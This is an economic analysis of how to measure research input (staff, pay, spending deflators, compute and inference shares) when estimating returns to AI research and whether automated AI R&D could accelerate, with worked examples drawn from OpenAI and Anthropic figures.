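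Headcount also becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Tadepalli can treat growth in human labor as growth in research input because AI did only a small share of the work in the period the estimate covers. That is no longer a safe assumption for new data. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That value is a poor measure of how much research the agents do, but a count of employees omits the agents' work entirely. If agents add substantially to research effort, headcount understates input growth and gives an r that is too high.

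A headcount also treats a new graduate and a leading scientist as the same amount of input. Tadepalli considers it implausible that any number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This would cause no error in the historical estimate if the mix of strong and weak researchers stayed stable, because effective research input would grow at the same rate as headcount. But if companies lowered their standards to hire faster, effective input grew more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than the headcount estimate. If they increasingly attracted the best researchers from elsewhere, the true r is lower.

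## What happens if workers are weighted by pay or skill?

Weighting workers by pay can move r above or below the headcount estimate of 1.29. The direction depends on whether a company has been hiring mainly senior or mainly junior researchers. To calculate wage-weighted labor, an analyst sorts workers into types and averages the growth of each type, using its share of total pay as the weight:

g_L = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

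Here g₁ is the growth in the number of workers of the first type, and s₁ is that type's share of total pay. Shares change as a company hires, so s₁ is usually the average of the shares at the start and end of the period.

The case for weighting workers by pay comes from the theory of competitive labor markets. An employer keeps hiring workers of a given type until one more would add only as much value as they cost. If seniors earn three times as much as juniors, an additional senior should contribute about three times as much research as an additional junior.

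### An example with senior and junior researchers

Suppose a company starts with 100 senior researchers, who earn $1.5 million a year each, and 300 juniors, who earn $500,000 each, so each group receives half of the total pay. Over the next year the company grows from 400 to 936 researchers, which matches OpenAI's staff growth of 0.85 log points, and pay rates stay the same. The table shows how r depends on whom the company hires, assuming output growth of 1.1.

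| Hiring pattern | Seniors after a year | Juniors after a year | Headcount growth | Wage-weighted growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly juniors | 150 | 786 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.52 |
| Same mix as before | 234 | 702 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Mostly seniors | 300 | 636 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.17 |

In the first row, the number of seniors grows by ln 1.5, or 0.41 log points, and the number of juniors by ln 2.62, or 0.96. Seniors' share of pay falls from 50% to 36%, which averages 43%. The index therefore grows by 0.43 × 0.41 + 0.57 × 0.96 ≈ 0.72. Headcount overstates the growth of research input here because most of the new people are juniors.

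Only an extreme change in the seniority mix would bring r down to one. The company would need about 433 seniors at the end of the year, more than four times as many as at the start, and they would make up 46% of its researchers instead of 25%.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines worker types. If the company promotes 100 juniors to senior positions, with senior pay, and nobody's work changes, the index still rises by about 0.28 log points. If the company starts hiring more talented juniors and pays them more, an index with only two types doesn't count the improvement.

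### The total wage bill

In the example above, the growth of the total wage bill gives the same result without the sorting, because pay rates are constant. In the first row, the wage bill rises from $300 million to $618 million, which is also growth of 0.72 log points. But the wage bill also rises when the same people get a raise, which does not necessarily mean that they do more research.

If pay per person at OpenAI grew by 0.2 log points (22%) a year, the wage bill would grow by 0.85 + 0.2 = 1.05 log points a year, and r would be 1.1/1.05, or about 1.05. The 0.2 figure is an assumption, chosen only to show the size of the effect.

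Whether research input grew by 1.05 depends on why pay rose. If OpenAI paid more because it was hiring better researchers, 1.05 is correct. If it paid more because good researchers were scarce and competitors were bidding for them, input grew by only 0.85 and r is still 1.29. If half of the raise reflects quality, r is 1.16. If pay had grown by 0.25 log points, or 28% a year, using the wage bill to measure input would give an r of exactly one, even if every researcher did the same work as before.

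Pay reflects differences in productivity between workers at one time better than it reflects changes in productivity over several years. A researcher's pay depends on both how much research they produce and how much that research is worth to an employer. When AI companies' revenue rises sharply, the same research becomes worth more, so pay can rise without any gain in productivity. This raises pay for both senior and junior researchers, so it has little effect on their shares of total pay, but it makes the wage bill grow faster. Removing this effect requires a wage index, and choosing one is part of the wider problem of choosing a deflator for research spending.

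### What frontier AI companies pay

The leading companies now pay so much, and so much of it in stock, that the choice of pay measure matters a good deal. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts stock compensation at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% for 18 technology companies.

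Anthropic's figures come from its filings for its initial public offering (IPO). Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion total, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing. The remaining $600 million or so covered salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $450,000 per employee per year. A wage measure that counted only cash would miss nearly two thirds of what Anthropic spent on its staff.

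The published figures are company-wide averages that include sales and support staff. Calculating wage-weighted labor would require the number and pay of each type of researcher for at least two years, and the figures provide neither.

Press reports give some evidence on why pay has risen, and much of it points to scarcity. Quartz interprets OpenAI's average stock grant of $1.5 million per employee as a sign of fierce competition for AI talent. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes stock grants as a defense against recruiting by Meta. OpenAI gave one-time bonuses in August to selected researchers and engineers, and dropped a rule that made employees wait six months before any of their stock vested (became theirs to keep). The bonuses raised pay for existing employees. Some of them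 may have become better at their jobs, but a one-time bonus meant to stop a competitor from hiring them is weak evidence of that.

Accounting costs can also change for reasons unrelated to quality or scarcity. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), an average of $1.58 billion a quarter. The third-quarter figure of $1.7 billion is about 8% higher. Yet IT之家 reports that staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or by about 0.92 log points a year. If hiring continued at that average rate through 2026, the cost per employee fell by nearly a quarter in a few months. Anthropic's researchers probably did not become a quarter less productive. Hiring may have slowed, or the first half of the year may have included large stock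 charges. Either way, an analyst who used the quarterly wage bill as the measure of research input would get very different values of r depending on which quarters they compared.

### Does pay track research contribution?

Even with perfect pay data, wage-weighted labor is accurate only if people who earn more contribute proportionally more to research. Stock pay is the most obvious problem with this assumption. At the IPO price of $83 a share, Anthropic's outstanding employee options and stock units cover shares with a gross value of $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per worker, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That equals about 34 years of the average employee's current cost to the company. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth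 $100 million or more.

Much of the difference between those early hires and everyone else reflects when they joined. Two equally good researchers can hold stock worth very different amounts if one joined three years earlier, when the shares were cheap. Valuing stock on the day the company grants it removes most of this distortion, but not all, since early employees may have received larger grants to compensate for the risk that the company would fail.

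Bidding wars cause a different error. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after one year. A billion dollars would cover the cost of an average Anthropic employee for about 780 years. An employer might rationally pay that much for someone whose ideas would improve a very expensive training run, or to keep them away from a competitor. In the second case, the pay partly measures the harm to the competitor. When a researcher moves between frontier companies, the field gains no researchers, however much the new employer pays.

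Pay weighting can also err in the other direction, making r too low, because a few people may contribute far more than their share of pay. The earlier comparison between Alec Radford and any number of first-year students is an extreme case. Suppose ten people at a company produce half of its algorithmic progress but receive 10% of its research pay. The company expands the rest of its research staff by 0.85 log points in a year, while the top ten stay the same. Using the starting shares as weights, pay-weighted input grows by 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.77, which gives an r of 1.44. Contribution-weighted input grows by only 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.43, which gives an r of 2.6.

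Nobody has measured how unequal contributions are at AI companies. One participant in an online discussion of returns to AI research guessed that the best researchers have perhaps ten times as much "research taste" as those at the 90th percentile. Research taste means the skills that determine how much someone learns from each experiment, such as choosing what to test and interpreting the results. If the guess is roughly right, the number of exceptional researchers matters more than the size of the staff. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its IPO filing. As quoted by IT之家, the company wrote that the density of talent matters more than the quantity, though a company selling shares has reasons to describe its staff that way.

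### Greenblatt's quality-adjusted estimate

In the same online discussion, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt adjusted for quality without using pay. Greenblatt guessed that the number of people working on large language model capabilities had roughly tripled each year, but that their average quality had declined, so the quality-adjusted workforce had only doubled. If 100 people become 300 and do twice as much work, the 200 newcomers add as much as the original 100, so each newcomer contributes half as much as an earlier researcher on average.

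Applying the same discount to the OpenAI example raises r from 1.29 to 2.1. Staff growth of 0.85 log points is equivalent to going from 100 employees to 234. If each of the 134 new employees counts as half of an existing one, effective labor rises from 100 to 167, or by 0.51 log points.

This discount is in some tension with the pay data. If average quality fell by a third each year, as Greenblatt's numbers imply, and pay tracked quality, we would expect average pay to fall too. Instead, OpenAI's stock pay reached a level unprecedented among technology startups. Scarcity could explain both the lower quality and the higher pay, since a company that can't find enough excellent researchers may hire weaker ones and still have to pay everyone more. Alternatively, the discount may be too large. Greenblatt acknowledged that he lacked good data on employee numbers and did not attempt a careful count.

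Greenblatt then also adjusted for the stepping-on-toes effect (duplicated work and time lost to coordination) by raising the twofold growth to the power of 0.7, which gives about 1.6. So a workforce that triples each year counts as the original staff working 1.6 times as fast.

Greenblatt put software progress at 3 to 4 times a year. With 3.5 as the midpoint, output growth is 1.25 log points, and the labor-only estimates of r are:

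| Measure of labor | Yearly growth factor | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 3.0 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Adjusted for quality | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| Adjusted for quality and coordination | 1.6 | 0.47 | 2.7 |

The last row is not directly comparable with a threshold of one. In the Jones equation, λ already accounts for coordination losses. If those losses reduce the growth of human labor in the historical data, they must also reduce the contribution of extra AI copies after automation. Counting them only in the historical data would make r look too high. The quality adjustment alone raises r from 1.14 to 1.81.

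Greenblatt's own headline number was 2.3, which is easy to mistake for an r. It was the factor by which algorithmic progress would rise if labor doubled, so the threshold was two. The calculation also included compute, which Greenblatt estimated had grown fourfold each year. Based on guesses and some poll questions, Greenblatt assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. That implies an exponent of 0.4 on compute (the base-ten logarithm of 2.5), and leaves 0.6 for labor. The steps were:

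1. Combine the growth of the two inputs: 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.31.
2. Divide software progress by this figure: 3.5/2.31 ≈ 1.52.
3. Multiply by the effect of doubling labor alone: 1.52 × 2^0.6 ≈ 2.3.

Greenblatt warned that the answer was very sensitive to the assumptions, and said it would be 1.56, well below the threshold, if researchers would slow down by a factor of three instead of 2.5. This appears to be an arithmetic error, because using three in the same formula gives about 2.03, barely above the threshold.

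Another participant replied with a more serious problem, which is that the 1.52 in the second step depends on the length of the period. Measuring growth over six months instead of a year changes it to 1.23 and lowers the final answer from 2.3 to 1.87. Research would then fall on the other side of the threshold, even though the data are the same. Dividing growth rates avoids this problem because the unit of time cancels out.

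The corrected calculation divides output growth of 1.25 by weighted input growth of 0.84, which gives an r of 1.5. The reply then multiplied this by labor's exponent of 0.6, because it assumed that only labor would keep growing after automation, and got 0.9. Greenblatt accepted the correction. Without the quality adjustment, the same calculation would have given 0.74, so the assumption about weaker hires raises the result substantially, but not above one.

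Tom Davidson, who helped produce Forethought's range of 1 to 4, thought the original estimate was too pessimistic for a different reason. Better algorithms make automated researchers smarter as well as cheaper, and he estimated that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency was worth about two doublings of research labor. That assumption raises 0.9 to 1.8.

Davidson also favored a larger coordination penalty, with an exponent of about 0.4 instead of 0.7. Greenblatt objected that 1,000 average researchers would then equal one working 16 times as fast, which seemed implausible. But Greenblatt found 0.4 reasonable for smaller changes in staff and moved to a central value of about 0.55. After the exchange, Greenblatt's estimate of the probability that software research could accelerate itself rose from roughly 50% to about 60%.

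## What happens if research input is measured in money?

If research input is measured in money, the OpenAI example gives an r between 0.83 and 1.08, depending on how the same spending is adjusted for prices. Some adjustment is necessary because a company that doubles its budget after all prices double can buy no more than before. Economists call the price index used for this a deflator.

### Spending divided by a skilled wage

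Wages are a common deflator for research spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective number of researchers". They compared this number with the pace of progress across industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

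An 18-fold increase over about four decades is roughly 0.07 log points a year. Chip density doubled about every two years, or grew by 0.35 log points a year, so r is about 5. Assuming skilled wages rose by 5% a year over the same decades, undeflated spending grew by about 0.12 log points a year, which would give an r of 2.9. The deflator makes a large difference, but both values are well above one.

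When a research budget goes entirely to pay, dividing it by the going wage gives a number of researchers that is partly adjusted for quality. A company that pays twice the going wage for better researchers counts as having two effective researchers for each person it hires.

The method can mislead when much of the money buys equipment. Suppose a company employs ten researchers at $1 million each and spends $20 million on compute. Dividing its $30 million budget by the $1 million wage gives 30 effective researchers. If the price of compute halves and nothing else changes, the company can run twice as many experiments, but the measure stays at 30. If pay doubles instead, the budget rises to $40 million and the wage to $2 million, so the measure falls to 20 even though the company has the same people and compute.

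### Subtracting the growth of prices

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method that allows each input to have its own price. Spending on any input is its price times its quantity, so in log points, growth in spending is growth in price plus growth in quantity. Averaging over all inputs, with each input's share of spending as its weight, gives

g_spend = g_prices + g_R

and therefore

g_R = g_spend − g_prices

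If labor and compute are the only inputs, g_prices is labor's share times the growth of pay, plus compute's share times the growth of the price of compute.

Bloom and colleagues deflate research spending by wages, which assumes that every input price grows at the same rate as wages. If the price of compute grows at a different rate, the error in input growth is compute's share of the budget multiplied by the gap between wage growth and compute price growth. Suppose wages rise by 0.2 log points a year and the price of compute falls by 0.26, a gap of 0.46. Deflating by wages then understates annual input growth by 0.05 log points if compute is 10% of the budget, and by 0.31 if it is 67%.

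Because of this gap, no ready-made deflator fits AI research, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. They would like each company to publish its yearly research spending and a deflator based on the prices it paid. They have not yet found a record of total research spending that covers several years.

### Three deflators for the OpenAI example

The OpenAI example includes growth in staff and compute spending, but not changes in pay or compute prices. The calculation below assumes that pay per person rises by 0.2 log points a year, as in the wage-bill example, and that the price of compute falls by 0.26 log points a year, so a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year.

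As before, the wage bill grows by 1.05. With a compute share of 0.67, total spending grows by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 1.05 ≈ 1.22

The mixed price index changes by

0.67 × (−0.26) + 0.33 × 0.20 ≈ −0.11

The overall price of research input falls because the drop in the price of compute outweighs the rise in pay. Input growth is spending growth minus price growth, so when the price falls, input grows faster than spending.

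| Deflator | Yearly growth of deflator | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| Pay per person at the company | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Mixed index of pay and compute prices | −0.11 | 1.33 | 0.83 |

Deflating the budget by pay raises r above one, while deflating it by the mixed index lowers r further below one. All three rows use the same company, budget and output.

The value of 1.08 depends on using OpenAI's own pay as the deflator. Bloom and colleagues used the wage of skilled workers in general, which has probably risen much more slowly than pay at a frontier AI company. If that wage rises by 0.04 log points a year, input grows by 1.18 log points and r is 0.93. Using a general inflation index that rises by 0.03 log points a year gives the same r after rounding. Skilled wages across the economy would have to rise by about 12% a year for r to reach 1.

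Using the company's own pay as a deflator has another weakness, because some of the rise in pay may reflect better researchers. If half of it does, the true price of labor rises by only 0.1 log points a year. Deflating by that price lowers r to 0.98, which puts the only result that was above the threshold below it.

The mixed index corrects for raises better than company pay does. If pay rises only because researchers are scarce, the increase adds equally to spending and to the mixed index, so it cancels out. Pay growth of zero, 0.2 or 0.4 would then give the same r, 0.83. With company pay as the deflator, the same three rates give 0.96, 1.08 and 1.25. Competition for researchers would therefore appear to raise the returns to research, because deflating by pay assumes that compute became more expensive too.

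The r of 0.96 calculated from Ho and Whitfill's figures is based on compute measured in dollars, which in effect assumes that the price of compute stays constant. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the quantity of compute grows by 1.56 log points instead of 1.3, and r falls to 0.83.

The assumed fall in the price of compute affects the size of this correction more than its direction. If the price falls by 0.1 a year, r is 0.90, and if it falls by 0.4 a year, r is 0.77. Compute would have to become about 8% more expensive each year for r to reach one.

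### Compute has no single price

Compute could become more expensive for a time, even while chips improve, because the price depends on how a company buys it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. According to the company's amended securities filing of November 2, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year commitments (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

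The filing's statement does not give the size of the premium, but a hypothetical one shows how much it could matter. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Suppose half of this went to short-term compute that cost 50% more per unit than the rest. The same compute under multi-year contracts would have cost about $8.3 billion, so the short-term contracts would have raised the average price by 20%, or 0.18 log points.

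If Anthropic switched to shorter compute contracts, the higher price would cancel more than two thirds of a year's assumed price decline. An analyst who adjusted for the usual trend in chip prices would then considerably overestimate how much compute Anthropic had bought. Over several years, the error would shrink if the company went back to longer contracts.

Estimates of rental prices also vary widely. To convert the computation behind Chinese companies' models into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that one high-end chip rented for between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. The top of that range is double the bottom, a difference of 0.69 log points, which is more than prices would fall in two and a half years at the assumed rate of decline. As with headcounts, a change of source partway through a series could easily outweigh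 the real trend.

Even with a correct price per chip-hour, spending doesn't determine how much computation a company performed. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and hardware sits idle between runs. A constant rate of waste has no effect on r. But if a company went from keeping its research chips busy 30% of the time to 40%, its research computation would rise by 0.29 log points with no change in spending or in the rental price.

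### What AI companies spend on research

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, five times the figure Ho and Whitfill used for their compute share. The larger figure covers all research and development, including experiments, synthetic data, models OpenAI never released, and about $500 million for the final training runs of released models.

Using $5 billion for compute with the budget's $700 million of salaries raises the compute share from 59% to 88%. Under the price assumptions above, r would be 0.87 without a deflator, 1.03 if spending is deflated by company pay, and 0.75 with the mixed index. The broader definition lowers all three values, but the choice of deflator still determines whether r is above or below one. The 88% is probably too high because salaries exclude stock, a large part of OpenAI's staff pay.

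Spending data from other companies provide a check on these shares. Epoch AI compiled figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published when they went public in January 2026. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports of the company's projections for 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. In the table, the compute share is spending on research compute divided by total spending on research compute and staff.

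| Company | Period | Research compute | Staff costs | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion (salaries only) | 59% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least 59% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Anthropic's compute share is a minimum because the $2.9 billion includes every cost other than compute. The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai may also be too low, since their staff costs can include people who do no research. Even so, all four shares fall within Ho and Whitfill's range of 59% to 75%, so their midpoint of 0.67 looks more reasonable than a guess based on one company would.

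These accounts are much less useful for measuring growth. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's table has $142 million for the last nine of those months. Unless MiniMax spent nothing on research compute in the first three months, the two figures must measure different things. This discrepancy can distort an estimate of growth, although it is harmless when estimating a share.

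Denain and Wu's figure for Z.ai, $216 million over a year, covers fees paid to outside compute providers but not hardware the company owns. If Z.ai switched from renting chips to buying them, its recorded spending on research compute could fall while its actual compute rose.

A company's own budget can also leave out work that others paid for. According to Anthropic, MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic therefore paid for some of the research behind MiniMax's models. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need less exploration because they can see what worked for the leaders. They found that final training runs took up 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax, compared with about 10% at OpenAI. But Z.ai's figure was only 12%, and they consider three companies too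 few to draw a conclusion from.

#### Growth in compute spending

The longest records cover all compute, including the chips that serve customers. You finds that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, or by 1.39 and 1.10 log points a year. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

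OpenAI's threefold growth is slower than the 1.3 log points in the OpenAI example. Replacing 1.3 with 1.10 and leaving everything else unchanged gives these values:

| Deflator | r with compute spending growth of 1.3 | r with compute spending growth of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Pay per person at the company | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Mixed index of pay and compute prices | 0.83 | 0.92 |

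Undeflated spending now gives an r slightly above one, while the mixed index still gives an r below one. The second column combines newer compute data with staff and output growth from an earlier period, so it is a sensitivity test, not an updated estimate. If efficiency has also grown faster since 2025, every value in that column is too low.

Total compute spending is a good guide to research compute only if research is a constant share of it. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025 include $2.7 billion of compute for running models for customers, leaving about 60% of the total for research. If that share fell to 40% over a year in which total compute spending quadrupled, research compute spending would grow by a factor of 2.7, or 0.98 log points instead of 1.39. With compute at 0.67 of research spending, this lowers the growth of total research spending by 0.27 log points, nearly as much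 as the difference between the lowest and highest input growth in the three-deflator calculation.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that Anthropic spent that $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Anthropic needs compute to earn that revenue as well as to do research, so the expense is not a research budget. It averaged about $4.5 billion a quarter, less than half of what the company spent in the third quarter. Some of the increase paid for more expensive short-term contracts, and some probably went to serving additional customers.

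Total company costs would be an even worse measure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $17.5 billion. According to Rijo, those costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. The filing also lists about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The commitments don't add to research input until Anthropic receives the compute and uses it for research.

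Better reporting could remove some of these problems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track the capital share of their research spending, which is close to the compute share. They consider it relatively easy to collect, and suggest that governments could receive it confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. The share alone would improve the weights in a mixed price index. Calculating input growth from a budget would also require the prices companies paid for compute and a measure of pay that separates raises from better hiring.

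## What happens if compute is counted alongside labor?

In the OpenAI example, adding compute to labor lowers r from 1.29 to about 0.96, because compute spending has grown faster than staff. How far r falls depends on compute's weight in the index. Ho and Whitfill set this weight to compute's share of research spending, and r drops below one when that share passes about 56%. The case for using spending shares comes from the theory of how a company chooses its inputs.

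### Why spending shares can serve as weights

Cunningham and colleagues start from a company that wants a certain amount of research effort at the lowest possible cost. In plain terms, their derivation has four steps:

1. At the lowest cost, the last dollar adds the same amount of research wherever the company spends it. If a dollar of compute added more than a dollar of labor, the company could cut labor by a dollar, replace it with less than a dollar of compute, and keep the difference.
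2. The effect of 1% more of an input is therefore proportional to what the company spends on that input. Suppose it spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on labor. One percent more compute costs $670,000 and one percent more labor costs $330,000. Each dollar adds the same amount of research, so the extra compute adds about twice as much as the extra labor.
3. If the company expands both inputs by 1%, research effort rises by 1%. Compute must account for 0.67 percentage points of that rise and labor for 0.33. Economists call these numbers elasticities, and here they equal the spending shares.
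4. Each input's contribution to the growth of research effort is its own growth rate times its elasticity. Adding up the contributions gives input growth.

In symbols,

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E

where S_L and S_E are the spending shares of labor and experiment compute, and g_L and g_E are their growth rates.

The third step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort. Larger teams duplicate more work, but because research effort is an index with no natural unit, Cunningham and colleagues can account for those losses in λ, the exponent on research effort in the Jones equation.

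The derivation doesn't require the shares to stay constant, so an analyst with yearly data could update the weights every year. An analyst with data for only one year has to apply that year's shares to the whole period. This is exact if research effort follows a Cobb-Douglas function, meaning compute raised to a fixed power times labor raised to a fixed power, with the two powers adding up to one.

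Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the same weighted average in a different way. Their main model uses experiment compute as the only research input. In an appendix, they replace it with a Cobb-Douglas mix of compute and labor and find that efficiency growth settles at r times the weighted average of the two inputs' growth rates. They also show that adding labor makes no difference if labor and compute grow at the same rate, because every choice of weights then gives the same input growth.

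### Compute shares and the threshold

In the OpenAI example, compute grows 0.45 log points a year faster than labor, so the growth rate of total input depends on how the two are weighted. With a compute share of s, input grows by 0.85 + 0.45s log points a year.

| Compute weight | Basis | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff alone | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| 0.40 | Greenblatt's guess about research with less compute | 1.03 | 1.07 |
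| 0.56 | Break-even | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | OpenAI's 2024 budget | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's midpoint | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | Ho and Whitfill's adjusted figure | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| 1 | Compute alone | 1.30 | 0.85 |

Every compute share in Ho and Whitfill's range puts r below one, but the lowest share only just does. If OpenAI had spent $800 million on labor in 2024 instead of $700 million, the compute share would have been 0.56 and r would have been one. The $700 million leaves out stock pay, which could easily have been worth another $100 million, although Ho and Whitfill's fuller accounting, which includes stock, raised the compute share. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which also points to a compute share of roughly two thirds.

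Compute's share probably rose over the period too. Under the earlier assumption about raises, OpenAI's wage bill grew by 1.05 log points a year and its compute spending by 1.3. If compute's share was 0.67 in 2024, it would have been about 0.55 in 2022 and 0.72 in 2025. With the same growth rates, r is 1.00 using the 2022 share and 0.94 using the 2025 share.

The break-even share is sensitive to the other numbers. If output growth were 1.2 instead of 1.1, the break-even share would be 0.78, and r would be above one across Ho and Whitfill's whole range. If the index measured compute in computations instead of dollars, compute would grow by 1.56 log points a year under the earlier price assumption, and the break-even share would be only 0.35.

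The weight of 0.40 in the table comes from the corrected version of Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which also uses a Cobb-Douglas index. It reflects Greenblatt's guess that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. A compute weight of 0.67 implies a slowdown of 4.7 times, and the break-even weight implies 3.6 times. Greenblatt's guess and OpenAI's budget give different estimates of how much research depends on compute, and in the OpenAI example these estimates put r on different sides of the threshold.

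With Greenblatt's own growth rates, raising the compute weight from 0.40 to 0.67 lowers r from 1.5 to 1.16. The weight would have to reach about 0.85 for r to fall to one.

### The calibration that gives exactly one

In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, r is one however labor and experiment compute are weighted, because both inputs and output grow at the same rate, ln 3.

The rate for output is based on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. The rate for labor is based on staff counts at frontier companies, which grew two- to threefold a year. The rate for experiment compute is based on an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

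With less rounding, r can fall on either side of one. If chips grow 3.3-fold a year, compute's share is 0.67 and output growth is unchanged, r is 0.95 if staff tripled each year and 1.07 if staff doubled. The chip figure is also only a rough proxy for experiment compute, since the world's chips include those that serve customers and those owned by companies that do no frontier research. One is a reasonable central guess for r, but these data can't establish that returns are exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use r as one of three factors in a longer condition for acceleration.

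### Compute that runs AI researchers

Their full index has a third input, inference compute for research. This is the compute that runs AI models while they write code, analyze results or do other research work:

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Cunningham and colleagues leave the third term, inference compute for research, out of their calibration. They think it was probably small until coding agents became common, and they have no data on its share of spending. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from July, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months.

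Even a small spending share matters when an input grows this quickly. A 100-fold increase is 4.6 log points, which is equivalent to 9.2 a year. Suppose inference makes up 5% of research spending and everything else grows at ln 3, or 1.10. Then input growth is

0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 9.2 ≈ 1.50

and r falls from 1 to 1.10/1.50, or about 0.73. In the OpenAI example, taking the 5% out of compute's share of 0.67 gives an r of 0.71.

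The 5% is an assumption. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers, because better estimates of r depend on it. Until companies publish that division, other assumptions are just as defensible:

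| Weight on inference | Yearly growth of inference | Input growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not counted | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| 2.5% | 9.2 | 1.30 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 1.91 | 0.58 |

The 5% calculation assumes a constant share of spending, which can't be right for an input whose share of research compute has just grown 100-fold. If the input ended the six months at 5%, it began at about 0.05%, and the average of the two is about 2.5%. The 2.5% row uses this average, which is the usual way to handle changing shares, and it brings r back up to 0.84.

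The growth rate of 6.2 comes from a different measure, token use. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that the number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) its AI agents used internally grew about 22-fold over the six months. Tokens and compute can grow at different rates because larger models need more compute per token, and the token count may include teams outside research, such as sales.

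Both measures leave out improvements in the models. Tadepalli multiplies inference compute by its efficiency to get the supply of automated labor, so if a model needs half the compute for the same work, the same amount of compute counts as twice the labor. Cunningham and colleagues similarly adjust inference compute for the capability of the model running on it. Either adjustment would raise measured input growth and lower r further.

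### Why the simple ratio fails during a surge

An r of 0.73 is not good evidence against accelerating software progress, because the ratio of growth rates is a valid estimate of r only on a steady growth path. Coding inference's share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months, which can't be part of such a path because a share can't exceed 100%. The share must have been at most 1% at the start of the period, and if it is now 5%, it can grow at most another 20-fold.

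When input growth jumps, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, and dividing one by the other in the meantime gives an r that is too low. Suppose the true r is one, with λ and β both equal to one. Input and output each grow by 1.10 log points a year until input growth jumps to 1.50 and stays there. The Jones equation gives the following path:

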